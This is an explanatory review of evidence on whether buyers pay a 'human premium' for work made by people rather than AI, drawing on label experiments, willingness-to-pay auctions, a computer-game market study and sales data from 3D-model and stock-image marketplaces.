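# Do people pay more for work made or delivered by humans? The evidence

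## What a human premium is and how it is measured

A human premium is the extra amount a buyer pays for a good or service of equal quality because a human made or delivered it. Buyers have long paid a similar premium for handmade goods. The idea matters more now that AI systems produce pictures, stories, software and medical advice that often match a person's work, usually at a far lower cost.

Buyers also care about quality, so the human premium alone does not determine whether human or AI work sells for more. The net price gap is the price buyers pay for human work minus the price they pay for AI work, and it reflects both the premium and any difference in quality. The premium can be positive even when the gap is negative. For example, a buyer might pay $1 extra because a human made the work, but $2 extra for the AI's work because she thinks it is better. She would then pay $1 less for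 the human's work.

Some researchers think people value human work in itself and will pay extra for it. Others think people say they prefer human work but don't act on that preference when they spend real money. Still others think the premium depends on the task, so a buyer might insist on a person for one job and not care for the next.

### Why the question matters for work

A human premium is the extra amount buyers pay for human involvement in itself. Sellers normally have no reason to keep a person in a job that a machine does as well and more cheaply. But if buyers value human involvement, which a machine cannot supply, some paid human work survives even where AI does it equally well.

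In *What will be scarce?* (April 2026), the economist Alex Imas argues that automation makes commodities cheap, meaning goods whose value does not depend on who made them. This leaves people richer, and as people get richer they spend a larger share of their income on goods whose value includes the person behind them, such as care, teaching, hospitality and craft. Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector. He expects jobs to move there much as they once left farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. As evidence, he cites current household spending. The richest fifth of US households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio is much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education. He also cites an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints. Imas writes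 that labour's share of total income may well shrink, and forecasts only that spending and employment will shift toward the relational sector and keep labour a substantial part of the economy.

The economist Philip Trammell doubts that today's spending patterns will hold in a much richer world. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), he imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000. They could have reasoned that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted, and would then spend nearly everything on singers. Incomes rose enormously, but people also invented cars and smartphones, and the share of spending on singers stayed close to zero. Trammell interprets recent American data the same way. At any given time, richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, but labour's share of income fell as the country grew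 richer because technology kept creating new uses for capital. He expects the taste for human work to slow the decline in labour's share but not reverse it.

Imas, who thinks singers are the wrong comparison, used the example of a doctor in a 2026 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Software could take over the insurance forms and the calls to drug companies, but the job would still belong to the relational sector if patients paid more to have a person deliver the diagnosis. Imas said economists lack the data to know whether patients would. He wants studies in which buyers put a price on a service done entirely by machines and on the same service with one task left to a human.

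Such studies cannot settle the two economists' disagreement about the long run, because Trammell's point concerns goods that nobody has invented yet. But they can test Imas's premise. If the premium turned out to be zero for most services, Imas's forecast would have no basis.

### Four kinds of evidence

Studies of the human premium measure ratings, stated intentions, incentivised payments or market sales. Much of the disagreement comes from treating one of these measures as if it were another.

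Ratings are scores for qualities such as beauty or originality. They usually come from a label experiment, in which researchers show different people the same or matched work and vary only what they say about who made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many of these experiments, including one in which the same paintings scored lower for liking, beauty, profundity and worth when they were labeled as AI-made. Such a drop is an AI disclosure penalty. Some authors also call the gap in ratings a human premium, but nobody pays anything, and a point on a rating scale has no fixed value in dollars.

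A label that lowers a work's rating does not necessarily lower what people will pay for it. People who rate a work highly do tend to pay more. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, found that readers who scored a story one standard deviation higher were willing to pay 27% more to finish it. But that correlation mostly reflects differences between keen and bored readers.

Stated intentions are what people say they would do. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for an AI-generated counterpart. They did not have to pay anything when they answered, and a yes could mean an extra cent or an extra hundred dollars.

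Incentivised payments come from experiments in which participants' answers decide what they actually pay and receive. These experiments usually measure willingness to pay, the highest price at which a person would still buy. Abel and Johnson collected ratings, intentions and payments from the same 654 Americans. Everyone read the opening of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed that Brown had written it, and half knew that an AI had. The participants said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, scored the writing, and then said whether they would have paid a different amount if the other kind of author had written it. The three measures did not agree. The weakness of such experiments is that the sums involved are very small, as the 50-cent bonus shows.

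Market sales can involve large sums, and no researcher is watching the buyers. Christie's 2025 auction of AI art brought in $728,784, according to *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025), with more than a third of that coming from one work by Refik Anadol that sold for $277,200. So some buyers will pay a lot for art made with AI. But Anadol is a well-known human artist, and nobody knows what the same bidders would have paid for the same image if he had painted it by hand. More generally, Conlon and Schwardmann say in *Creative destruction* (2026) that no naturally occurring market varies only whether humans had a hand in a product, or only what consumers know about it, so they built an artificial market in computer games.

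### Getting buyers to state their true value

If a researcher asks a buyer for the highest price she would pay and then charges her that amount, she will name a figure below her true maximum. To avoid this, experimenters use her answer to decide whether she buys, but set the price some other way.

In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, which three researchers of those names published in 1964, the something else is chance. Burchardi, de Quidt and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Willingness to Pay Elicitation Mechanisms in the Field*, describe three steps:

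1. The buyer states the most she would pay.
2. A random draw produces a price.
3. If her figure is at least as high as the price, she buys at the drawn price. Otherwise she pays nothing and goes without.

Suppose a print is worth exactly $5 to a buyer. If she says $7, the overstatement matters only when the price drawn is between $5 and $7. At $6, for instance, she has to buy and ends up a dollar worse off. If she says $3, the understatement matters only when the price is between $3 and $5. At $4, she misses a purchase that would have left her a dollar better off. At any other price, the result is the same as if she had told the truth. Misstating her value can therefore hurt her but never help her, which is why economists call truth-telling a weakly dominant strategy.

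An honest answer is still the buyer's best choice, but a careless one costs her little on average. If every price between zero and some maximum M is equally likely and she misstates her value by an amount d, the price falls between her true and stated values with probability d/M. Her average loss in that range is d/2, so the expected cost of the error is d²/2M. With prices from $0 to $10, being a dollar off costs five cents on average. Conlon and Schwardmann drew prices between $0 and $1, where an error of ten cents costs about half a cent on average.

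A second-price auction also gives people a reason to bid their true value, but rivals' bids set the price instead of chance. Each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the print is again worth $5 to her and the best rival bid is $4. If she bids $5, she wins and pays $4. Lowering her bid to $4.50 saves nothing, since she still pays $4, and lowering it to $3.50 loses her the print. Bidding above $5 changes the outcome only when a rival has also bid above $5, and then, if she wins, she pays more than the print is worth to her. As Bulow and Roberts (1989) explain, bidding something other than her true value matters only when it loses her the print or makes her overpay in this way, and both leave her worse off.

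*Valuing AI Art* (2024), the plan for a laboratory experiment at Newcastle University, uses the auction. Groups of four students bid on ten small prints, one after another, and learn no results until the end. The researchers then pick one round at random and carry out only that sale, so bidders have no reason to hold money back for a later print. They also explain why bidding one's true value is best and run a practice exercise that corrects students who bid otherwise.

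Participants need these methods explained to them. Burchardi and colleagues note that even highly educated people can find second-price auctions hard to understand. Their own test of the random-price method was encouraging. They offered 200 villagers in Uganda a voucher that anyone could exchange for 1,400 shillings in cash, so the optimal bid was known, and about 86% of the villagers made it. *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* (2022) points to growing evidence that people's answers also shift with the distribution of possible prices, which is a more stubborn problem. It probably matters less for a human premium, because the premium is a difference between groups. If the price range shifts every group's answers by the same amount, the shift cancels out. Random error remains, though, and a small study with noisy answers can easily miss a premium of a few cents.

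### A worked example

The figures below are invented. Four groups of buyers say the most they would pay for a print. Two groups see a human artist's print and two see an AI's, and within each pair only one group knows who made it.

| | Human print | AI print | Human minus AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who do not know the maker | $5.00 | $5.50 | −$0.50 |
| Buyers who know the maker | $5.60 | $5.20 | +$0.40 |
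| Effect of knowing | +$0.60 | −$0.30 | +$0.90 |

The top row is a blind comparison, in which the judges do not know who or what made each work. Buyers there like the AI print better and pay 50 cents more for it. Buyers who know the maker pay 40 cents more for the human print. Disclosure has moved the gap in the human's favour, and this 90-cent shift is the human premium. The net price gap is 40 cents, which is the premium minus the AI print's 50-cent advantage in quality. Someone who surveyed only informed buyers would mistake the 40 cents for the whole premium.

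The 90-cent total is more reliable than the two figures that make it up, because the split between them depends on what uninformed buyers assume. If those buyers had assumed that every print was human work, they would have learned nothing from a human label, and the entire effect would have appeared as a fall in the price of the AI print. The total holds as long as uninformed buyers suspect AI equally often for both prints. If they can spot the AI print, the top row already reflects some of the premium, and the calculation comes out too low. The *Valuing AI Art* plan guards against this by using only images whose source online judges could not detect.

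That plan has the same four groups as the table, but it also pairs human and AI images for which people gave similar hypothetical prices. The quality difference should then be close to zero, and the net price gap close to the premium. A follow-up plan, *Valuing AI Art* (2026), keeps the pairing, adds mugs printed with haiku, and drops the uninformed groups, so the accuracy of its estimate will depend on how closely the pairs match. Abel and Johnson removed the quality difference by giving everyone the same text. That is the cleanest way to isolate a premium, but because there is only one text, it can't show how a real Jason Brown story would sell against one written by AI.

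Suppose the AI improves, so that uninformed buyers would pay $6.50 for its new print, and an AI label still lowers that price by 30 cents. Informed buyers then pay $6.20 for the AI print and $5.60 for the human one. The human premium is still 90 cents, but the net price gap is now minus 60 cents, so buyers pay more for the AI print even though they care who made it. In this example, the human print sells for less once the AI's advantage in quality is worth more than 90 cents to buyers.

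The artist may lose work even if buyers will pay more for the human print. A net price gap of 40 cents covers the artist's labour only if the human print costs at most 40 cents more to produce, which is hard to achieve when competing with software. But an average premium can hide a minority of buyers who would pay much more. A premium of 90 cents could mean that every buyer would pay 90 cents extra, or that one in ten would pay $9 extra and the rest nothing. In the second case, the artist would keep those buyers even against the improved print, and could charge them several dollars more than the machine's price.

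## The case that people value human authorship in itself

The strongest evidence that people value human authorship in itself comes from label experiments with creative work. Most of them measure ratings, and only a few measure payments.

### The same pictures under two labels

In an early experiment of this kind, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023, *Humans versus AI*) showed 149 people online 30 pictures, all made by an AI image generator. For each participant, the researchers randomly labelled each picture "human-created" or "AI-created", so the same picture could have different labels for different people. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they liked each picture, how beautiful and profound it was, and how much money it would be worth.

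The human label raised all four scores. The gap was 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) for liking, 0.22 for beauty, 0.47 for profundity and 0.61 for worth. Conventionally, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People liked the pictures labelled "AI" almost as much, but thought they were less profound and worth less. Worth was a rating like the other scores, on a scale from "none at all" to "worth quite a lot".

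A second experiment, with 148 people, found the same pattern and tested possible reasons for it. Participants also scored each picture on how much emotion it stirred, how easily they could imagine a story in it, how much it meant to them and how much effort had gone into it, and they guessed how long it took to make. The human label raised all of these. When the researchers compared pictures with similar scores on these questions, the human label's general advantage disappeared.

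Perceived effort had the closest link to worth. An extra point for effort went with 0.27 more points of worth, compared with 0.12 for an extra point for story. An extra point for effort also went with about 0.23 more points of liking when a picture was labeled as human-made, but only 0.11 when it was labeled as AI-made. People imagined stories more easily in pictures labeled as human-made, but a higher story rating went with a larger increase in liking for those labeled as AI-made. Bellaiche and colleagues suggest that people may treat effort as a sign of quality only when the effort is human.

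People who value effort only as a sign of quality should stop caring about it once they can judge quality for themselves. Those who admire effort for its own sake should keep paying for it even when a machine's picture looks just as good, and only this motive creates a human premium. The experiment can't separate the two motives. Participants scored effort after seeing the label, and some may have raised the score to match a liking they already felt.

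### A penalty that is hard to remove

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran much larger tests with creative writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. The researchers preregistered all 16, recording their plans before they collected the data. Participants read a poem or a short piece of prose, usually by ChatGPT. Some were told that an AI had written it, and others that a person had. In most of the experiments that person was described only as "a participant in a prior study", so fame can't explain the result. The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, or about 0.3 points for a piece that would otherwise score 5 out of 7.

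The researchers tried many ways to shrink this penalty. They moved stories from the first person to the third, and replaced human characters with animals, aliens and robots. They asked some readers to judge objective quality instead of artistry, and first showed others an article about how well AI handles emotions or reasoning. None of these changes reliably reduced the penalty. It was smaller for stories about aliens in one experiment, but not in the next. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture made the penalty larger in one experiment and had no clear effect in two repeats. In the last experiment, the AI label lowered ratings even for prize-winning stories from a human writing competition, which rules out clumsy machine prose as the cause.

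Authenticity was the explanation that held up best. In every experiment that asked about it, readers found the writing less authentic when they thought an AI was involved, and the remaining penalty was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for this. Perceived authenticity therefore seems to be a mediator, meaning that the label leads to the penalty by making the writing seem less authentic. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the penalty itself, because the researchers could randomly assign labels but not feelings of authenticity. A reader who dislikes a text for some other reason may also call it inauthentic.

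Experiments like these may exaggerate people's dislike of AI by describing it as an artist. In PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, the researcher de Rooij points out that real artists normally use AI as a material, and that talk of an AI artist brings to mind machines replacing people. But readers also reacted to AI involvement when a person remained the author. Raj, Berg and Seamans tested a label saying that a person had written the story with an AI model. With the prize-winning stories, this lowered the score by 0.39 points, the same as a label that credited the AI alone.

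The ratings don't show that readers would pay more for human work. One of the 16 experiments let readers give up a 10-cent bonus for another piece of writing, and the AI label had no detectable effect on their choice. Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025) reports a similar gap between beliefs and payment in Abel and Johnson's study.

### Marking human work up or AI work down

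When human-labelled work scores higher than AI-labelled work, people may be giving the human extra credit or marking the work down because AI was involved. The human premium is the same either way, but a human label only helps a seller if it raises people's opinion of the work. To find out which is happening, researchers compare work carrying each label with unlabelled work.

Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline concluded that people favor work they know is human. In their study, *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion* (2023), professional writers and GPT-4 produced advertising copy and campaign messages. Readers who didn't know the source thought the AI's versions were better. Telling them the source narrowed the AI's lead but did not reverse it. Readers gave a text a higher score when they knew a human expert had written it, but learning that AI was involved made no difference.

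*Bias Against AI Art Can Enhance Perceptions of Human Creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) found that people value art less when it is labelled as AI-made. In one of its six experiments, 415 people rated the same 28 images. Those told that an AI had made every image rated them as less expensive and less skilful than those who saw no labels did. In the last experiment, an AI label lowered people's estimates of a painting's value by 62% and of the time it took to make by 77%.

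The two results are more compatible than they seem, because the effect of each label depends on what people assume without one. In a pilot study, Horton and colleagues found that people took most of their images for human work, regardless of who made them, which would explain why the effect appeared as a lower valuation of work labelled as AI-made. Zhang and Gosline's result would make sense if their readers already suspected that a machine had written the copy. If that is right, human labels should become more useful as AI work spreads and people stop assuming that a person made what they see.

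Horton and colleagues also found that people rated the same human-labeled painting as more creative after seeing a painting labeled "AI" than after seeing another labeled "human." They replicated the effect in a representative sample of 709 Americans. Columbia Business School, where the researchers worked, says the comparison also increases the human work's value, but the paper's claim is about creativity. Horton advises artists at fairs to remind visitors that algorithms produce much of the art on Etsy, while the work in front of them is handmade.

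The 62% figure reflects what people estimated a painting was worth, and nobody had to pay. Some of these experiments also used labels describing a program that "imagines and paints images entirely of its own accord", the kind of wording de Rooij criticises. When Horton and colleagues described a painting as a collaboration between an artist and an AI, people valued it more than AI work and less than human work. In the writing experiments, people penalised collaboration as much as AI authorship, so it is unclear how much credit a human artist keeps after using AI.

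Some of the mark-down may come from moral objections. Psychologists reported in Scientific American that teaching people how AI art is made did not change how attractive they found the images. The psychologists concluded that the lesson had made people think about ethics instead. A buyer who objects to how AI companies obtained their training pictures might pay extra for human work without caring about human effort. That premium could shrink if the companies began paying artists for the pictures.

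### What people believe when there is no label

Pictures online often carry no label, so viewers have to guess who made them. *Beauty Is Human*, from October 2026, analyses a test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran two years earlier. More than 11,000 people looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and judged which ones a human had made. The median score was 60%, not much better than guessing.

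Afterwards, 9,152 of them named a favourite picture that they had also judged. They had called their favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people called the same pictures human-made only 54.6% of the time. The difference was about as large for AI favourites as for human ones, so it did not come from recognising real human work. Even among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and four out of five of those people believed a person had made it.

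This could be because people enjoy a picture more when they think a person made it, which would support the case for a human premium, or because they like a picture first and then decide that only a person could have made something so good. We can't tell which from the art test, but a poetry experiment reanalysed in the same paper gives some support to the first explanation. Participants told that named poets had written a set of poems scored them 0.81 points higher on a seven-point scale than participants told that an AI had. So beliefs about the author can change how much people like a poem, although famous names such as Shakespeare's probably account for part of the difference.

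Neither dataset includes payments. But if buyers do pay extra for work they believe is human, sellers of unlabelled AI pictures could also earn that premium when buyers mistake the pictures for human work.

### Bids for art prints

Alex Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for physical art prints. They varied the described level of AI involvement and whether the print was the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44%, but of AI-generated prints by only 21%. Imas thinks this is because people believe a machine could always make the work again, however few copies the seller promises. In earlier experiments with Kristof Madarasz, he found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others would be excluded from getting it. If AI work never feels exclusive, it loses much of that extra value.

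Imas's 44% and 21% each compare the price of a print's only copy with its price when there are many copies, the first for human prints and the second for AI prints. Neither shows whether people paid more for the human print than for the AI one. Suppose, with invented prices, that both kinds sell for $10 when there are many copies. The only copy of the human print then sells for $14.40 and the only copy of the AI print for $12.10. But if the AI print starts at $12, its only copy sells for $14.52, slightly more than the human one. Imas's percentages fit both cases. They do show that scarcity raises the price of the human print relative to the AI print, by about 19% (1.44 divided by 1.21 is 1.19).

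This advantage applies mainly to things a seller can make scarce, such as a painting. It applies less to novels, because novelists usually want as many readers as possible and readers don't generally value a paperback for being unique. Imas extends the argument to teachers, nurses and therapists, whose attention is naturally limited, but the print experiment can't test that extension.

Adele Wang, in the podcast *All Things Human*, describes a University of Chicago study, possibly the same one, in which people bid real money for prints with different amounts of AI involvement. Wang says bidders lowered their bids almost as much for a print with 1% AI involvement as for one with 30%. That would be more direct evidence of a human premium than the gains from exclusivity, and it would match the results for writing, where any AI involvement seemed to spoil the work. But Wang gives no prices, so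 the podcast doesn't establish how much more bidders paid for the fully human print.

### Labels that promise a human author

Writers' organisations have begun to certify human work. The Authors Guild, an American writers' association, launched a "Human Authored" mark in 2025. Bowdoin College links the Guild's labelling effort to the growing number of AI-generated books on sale. A book qualifies if a person wrote the text, though the author may use AI for small jobs such as checking spelling and grammar. The Guild relies on the author's declaration that the book meets these rules. The author also signs a licence to use the mark, and the Guild lists the book in a public database. The Writers' Union of Canada introduced its own scheme in November 2026.

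These schemes suggest that writers expect readers to prefer human books, and perhaps to pay more for them, but they are not evidence that readers do. To test that, someone would have to sell the same book with and without the mark and compare sales or prices.

A label that buyers can't check may also fail to hold a higher price, even if they care a great deal about human authorship. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the market for used cars. Suppose buyers would pay 90 cents extra for a print if they were certain a person made it. If half of the "human-made" labels are false, the label is worth only about 45 cents to them. An honest artist whose print costs 60 cents more to make than an AI print then loses 15 cents on each sale and stops selling. The share of false labels rises, so buyers pay even less and more honest artists leave. De Cooman (2025), in *EU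 rules of origin, signalling and the potential erosion of the art market*, connects generative AI's threat to the art market with signalling, the ways a seller can credibly show something the buyer can't see.

The penalty for AI involvement makes this worse, because if readers dislike a book written with AI's help as much as one written entirely by AI, an author who used a little AI has a strong reason to hide it. The label's rules also have to specify which uses of AI are allowed, and some readers may object to uses that the rules permit.

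Defenders of the labels can reply that a label doesn't have to be perfect. If only 5% of the labels in the example were false, the label would still be worth about 86 cents, more than enough to cover the artist's extra cost. The Guild licenses its mark as a trademark, so it can take legal action against someone who uses it falsely, and the public listing ties the claim to a particular book and author. Authors also risk their reputations by lying. If a false label earns $900 in extra sales and the chance of being caught is 5%, lying pays only if exposure would cost the author less than $18,000. A novelist with a long career ahead could easily lose more than that, but a seller who publishes hundreds of books under invented names could switch to a new name.

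Artists can also let buyers watch them work. Horton, who expects "Verified Human Content" labels to appear online, gives the example of a museum that employs an artist to paint in its lobby and then sells the painting. Buyers who watched would not need a label, although few artists could sell all their work that way.

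## The case that the preference disappears when people pay

In several experiments that charged people real money, telling them whether a human or an AI made the work had no detectable effect on what they paid, even when it changed their opinion of the work.

### Lower ratings at the same price

Abel and Johnson interrupted their short story as the main character, a professor struggling to finish a novel, began replying to a student who had used AI for an assignment. To read the ending, readers offered part of their bonus and, separately, up to six minutes of copying out text. Abel and Johnson then randomly selected which offer counted and what the price was.

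Readers who knew an AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower overall, with the largest drops in authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But the two groups' average offers of money differed by only 0.2 cents (1.1%), the time they offered to work by about two seconds, and the time they spent reading by about 2%. Chance could easily explain all three differences.

About 62% of readers said their offer would have been the same whether the author was a human or an AI, 36.6% said they would pay more for a human's story, and 1.5% said they would pay more for an AI's. Of those who favoured the human, 81% said human writing was more meaningful and 64% said they cared about writers' livelihoods. The AI label lowered this group's ratings by half a standard deviation, but those who saw it offered about as much money and work as those who thought Brown was the author.

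The results of Abel and Johnson's study are consistent with no premium or a small one, but not a large one. Abel and Johnson could rule out effects above 0.18 standard deviations of the offers, which could be as much as 4 cents. If the label's effect on ratings (0.28 standard deviations) carried over to payments at the rate seen across readers, 4.8 cents per standard deviation, it would lower offers by only about 1.3 cents, from an average of about 18 cents. For the readers who favoured human writing, the predicted drop is 2.4 cents, but there were only about 240 of them, so that estimate is less precise.

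The readers were also halfway through the story when they made their offers. Someone who dislikes AI writing might never start an AI story, but may still want to know how it ends after reading half of it. Abel and Johnson recorded reading time partly to check for this, since readers could choose how much attention to give from the first line. They also point out that their readers paid in private, while some buyers may pay extra for human work because others will see them do it.

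### Why people might say yes and not pay

The share of people who said they would pay more for human work was twice as high in the *Struggle Premium* survey as among Abel and Johnson's readers, who had just decided how much of their own bonus to give up. The samples and questions also differed, so we can't be sure why the shares did. But people can say yes in a survey to express support for artists without paying anything. Researchers had documented a gap between hypothetical and real payments long before AI stories were sold.

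A low rating and a willingness to pay can also both be sincere, because people can judge a story's merit separately from how much it entertains them. Abel and Johnson asked participants, among other things, whether the story deserved to appear in a top literary journal. A reader might think that a machine's story doesn't deserve to and still be curious enough about the ending to pay for it.

Another possible reason is that the surveys asked people to compare human and AI work, while each of Abel and Johnson's readers made an offer for a story with only one label. A shopper who sees both side by side might care more about the difference. If so, experiments that show each buyer only one label would understate the premium in a shop that displays both.

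### Auctions of prints and mugs

A print is a better test of this view than the end of a story, because the buyer takes it home and can show it to other people. Tom Lane, Harry Pickard and Matthew Walker auctioned prints to students in the laboratory experiment described earlier. Their 2025 working paper, *No silver lining*, gives the result in its subtitle as "consumer indifference between human and AI production".

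This experiment could also have missed a modest premium. The original plan, *Valuing AI Art*, called for 240 students, with 60 in each of four groups. According to the follow-up plan, also titled *Valuing AI Art*, bids in the two groups that knew the maker had a standard deviation of £2.33. With 60 people in each group, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it is about £1.20 or more, and a premium half that size would still matter to many artists.

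The researchers designed the follow-up to detect a gap of about 58p in bids, and planned to recruit 1,068 people from the general population instead of students. Each bidder had £12 to spend on either prints or haiku mugs. The human pictures came from art students, a university library and a German museum, and the AI pictures came from the image generator Midjourney. The human haiku were old public-domain poems, and the AI model Claude wrote the others. Before the auctions, the researchers registered a prediction that people would bid less for both products when they knew an AI had made the picture or poem.

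The resulting paper went online in July 2026, but TUHH's announcement, *A Silver Lining?* (2026), doesn't report whether the prediction was right. If it was, the follow-up is the main evidence against the view that the preference disappears when people pay, because it used real money, ordinary adults and objects that people keep. Wang's account that even slight AI involvement lowered the Chicago bids for prints already points in that direction. If the researchers instead found no significant difference, and bids varied about as much as in the laboratory, their data would rule out a premium above roughly 80p.

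Buyers can't support a long-dead poet by bidding more for a mug, so even a clear result from these auctions would probably miss much of one reason for paying more, the concern for livelihoods that Abel and Johnson's readers expressed.

### A market for computer games

Conlon and Schwardmann built a market in which the designers did earn what buyers were willing to pay. Their three studies had 1,025 participants in total and produced more than 1,600 computer games.

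In the first study, 296 Americans designed games and then bought one another's. Each designer started with a plain black-and-white game, such as one like Tetris or Pong, and improved it by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. Between rounds, they played the current version to see what needed changing. For the AI-only games, a language model received one prompt asking it to make the basic game more creative, engaging and fun. It wrote a single description, and the same coding agent built the game. The AI could not play the resulting game or improve it, which put it at a disadvantage.

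The second study recruited 180 professionals: 51 from the video game industry, 70 graphic designers and 59 content creators. In the third study, 549 new participants only bought games, choosing among games made by amateurs, professionals and AI.

Buyers tried each game and then stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play it for at least a minute instead of the basic version. In the first study, they were willing to pay an average of $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for the human designers'. Buyers in the third study also valued the AI's games 0.16 standard deviations more than the professionals' and rated them more fun, creative and polished. The AI's games may have done better because the AI supplied more ideas. It sent the coding agent one message per game, averaging 235 words, while a professional's messages about a game totaled 89 words on average and an amateur's totaled 60.

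Amateur designers had predicted that their own games would fetch 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals had predicted 17 cents more. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game.

These prices show that buyers preferred the AI's games, but not whether they cared who made them. To find out, Conlon and Schwardmann told some buyers how each game was made and did not tell others. As with the invented prints, the human premium is how much the AI's lead shrinks when buyers are told. The table gives the AI's lead in cents. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures, and the range for the combined studies is approximate.

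| | AI's lead, blind | AI's lead, disclosed | Human premium | 95% range for the premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 11.8 | 7.5 | 4.3 | −4 to 13 |
| Studies 1 and 3 together | 6.8 | 6.0 | 0.8 | −5 to 7 |

In the combined data, the premium is less than a cent. If the labels had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large 79% of the time. The first study's estimate of 4.3 cents is more than a tenth of the price of a human-designed game, but it is well within what chance could produce. Even a premium of 7 cents, the top of the combined range, would only about cancel the AI's advantage in quality, so buyers would pay roughly the same for both kinds of game. A human designer who cost more than the AI would still struggle to compete.

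The result depends on buyers noticing the labels, and in the third study they generally did. When the researchers asked them who had designed each game, they answered correctly for 92.8% of games. Buyers who weren't shown the labels couldn't tell the AI's games from the human ones, as the comparison requires. They put the chance of a human designer at 59.3% for the AI's games and 58.2% for the human ones. Many buyers also valued both kinds of game, so they could compare the two labels, which Abel and Johnson's readers could not.

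Concern for the designers' income didn't produce a premium for human work either. In the third study, the researchers told some buyers that a human designer would receive whatever they were willing to pay, and others that their answer would not affect the designer's earnings. The AI's lead was about the same in both groups and in the blind group, although the estimate for each group is less precise than the combined estimate.

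One objection is that buyers knew every human designer had worked with an AI, so the experiment compared an AI working alone with a person directing one. If buyers object to any AI involvement, as Raj, Berg and Seamans's readers did, they might pay extra for a game made without AI, and the experiment couldn't have detected this. Still, the comparison is the right one for the growing number of human designers who use AI.

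Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that their market involved small sums, a few minutes of play and games made in minutes instead of weeks. But $0.37 for about a minute of play is roughly twice what a cinema ticket costs per minute. A more serious limitation is that buyers knew nothing about the designers as people. The researchers expect their findings to apply to the creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about music or books, where a few stars earn much of the money. They say buyers might pay more for human work if they became familiar with a particular maker.

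### Sales on two marketplaces

Sales of 3D models seem to show that the preference persists when people pay. Game designers, architects and video producers buy digital models for their work on CGTrader, an online marketplace. Fabbaloo's *CGTrader Report Reveals 3D Model Marketplace Trends, AI Performance* reports that models made with AI were 17.6% of uploads but earned only 1.1% of revenue. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’*, gives similar figures.

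Comparing uploads with revenue makes AI models look less popular than they are. CGTrader began accepting them only about a year before the report, so they compete for sales with older human-made models in a catalogue of more than two million that had been growing for much longer. Uploads also depend on production costs, because when a product costs almost nothing to make, people can profitably upload work that hardly anyone buys. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They’re Told It’s AI* (2026) points out that a million songs with one stream each earn as much as one song with a million streams.

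A fairer comparison uses only the models that sold. AI models made up 2.6% of sales and 1.1% of revenue between June 2025 and May 2026, so the average sale of an AI model brought in about 42% as much as the average sale of a human-made one. But sellers may price AI models low because they are cheap to make, and a buyer who pays $10 for a model might have been willing to pay $25.

CGTrader's chief executive, Dalia Lasaite, thinks the reason is quality. She told Rogelberg that buyers want very good models and so tend to choose human-made ones, "at least at this point". In the company's survey, 20% of customers had tried an AI model and found it inadequate, while 5% had tried one and found it worked well. Technical quality affects sales of other models too. In CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026*, 18.4% of models with realistic surface materials sold, compared with 13.2% of those without,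 at nearly the same price. If AI models have technical faults more often, they would sell badly even to buyers who don't care who made them.

Dennis Zhang, who studies marketing at Washington University in St. Louis, found a similar pattern in smartphone apps. He estimates that AI coding agents had increased app launches by about 160% by April 2026, but fewer apps were getting more than ten reviews. Zhang suggests that inexperienced developers are making worse apps with AI, and that some users may avoid obviously AI-made apps because they value human work, but he can't separate the two explanations with his data.

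On a large marketplace for stock images, by contrast, buyers readily chose AI work. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied what happened after the platform began accepting AI images in December 2022. The platform still banned AI images from some subjects because those containing brand names raised legal problems. Goldberg and Lam compared changes in the subjects that allowed AI images with changes in those that didn't. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected both.

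Allowing AI images increased total sales by 39%, but sales of non-AI images fell substantially. The number of active sellers who did not use AI fell by about 23%. The platform labelled AI images and charged the same price for every image, so buyers could have chosen human-made ones at no extra cost. A strong general preference for human images is therefore unlikely, at least among these buyers.

But because prices were uniform, we can't tell how much more a buyer would have paid for a human image. Customers paid a monthly subscription for a set number of images, so choosing a human picture over an AI one didn't change their bill. Most were businesses that also wanted pictures nobody had used before, partly because original pictures help their pages rank higher in search results. AI sellers supplied many new pictures, and Goldberg and Lam estimate that variety rose by 28% to 35%. A journalist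 who needs a picture of a woman filling up her car might slightly prefer a photograph but choose an AI image because it fits the article best.

Legal rules also affected which human sellers survived. A picture of a recognisable person requires that person's permission, which may be harder to obtain for an AI-generated likeness. Human sellers did better in subjects that mainly showed people than in other subjects. Buyers may have wanted to avoid a legal dispute, so sales alone don't show that they preferred human photography.

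Differences in quality could explain why AI work sold well on one marketplace and badly on the other. A stock image only has to look right, while a 3D model also has to function in the buyer's game or film, where faults in its construction cause extra work.

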